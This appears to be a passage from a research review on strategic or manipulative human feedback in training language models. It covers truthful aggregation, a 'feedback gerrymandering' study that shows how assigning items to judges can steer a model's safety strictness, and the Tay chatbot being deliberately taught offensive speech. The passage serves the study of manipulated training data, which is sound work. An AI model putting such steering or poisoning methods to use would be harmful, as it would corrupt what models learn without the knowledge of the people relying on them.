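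When someone can check the answers later, teachers can be rewarded for honesty with influence instead of money. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider drivers who report on traffic, and whose reports gain or lose weight once road sensors show who was right. They prove that honesty is then each driver's best strategy, and that the total shortfall compared with always trusting the most accurate driver grows only as √T over T rounds, rather than in proportion to T, as it does when the reports are combined by taking their median. This method wouldn't work for Ana, because no sensor can show whether she really likes 20 degrees.

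### Steering with honest answers

Whoever assigns items to human judges can influence the trained model, even if every judge is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, give the example of Alice, who tends to find health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to find political ones unsafe. Assigning each the topic they judge more strictly makes the trained model stricter, although both do the same amount of work.

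Liu and colleagues tested this by selecting from judgments that real people had already made. In one test, 104 people each judged three chatbot answers. The share of new answers that the model flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher with assignments designed to produce strict judgments than with assignments that ignored past judgments. In three other tests the increase was 5 to 9 points, and in one of these it could have been due to chance. With ratings of hazards in road videos, they could push the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. Fixing some assignments in advance, by a rule that ignores past judgments, reduced the gap between the raised and lowered scores.

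### Do people really mislead learners?

There is good evidence that people misreport when it benefits them, but little evidence that they do so to change a learned reward. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied about their background or the devices they owned to qualify for better-paid work. They also cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, which they attribute to wanting influence. Forecasters might equally do this because people complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine.

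Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is a clear case of people deliberately misleading a learner. Fickinger and colleagues recount that pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. However, Tay learned to talk like its users and did not infer a reward from them. Zhang and colleagues mention a much larger deception from the Second World War, Operation Fortitude, which the Allies used to hide where they would invade France.

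No experiment in this section gave real people a reason to mislead a robot and then recorded what they did. Fickinger, Zhang, Landolt and their colleagues simulated the strategic behavior, and Liu and colleagues reused honest judgments. We therefore don't know how often people would exaggerate as Ana does, or by how much. They may do it less than the theory predicts. The advisers in Sumers and colleagues' mushroom experiment often told the truth when exaggerating would have worked better, although nobody there stood to gain at another person's expense.
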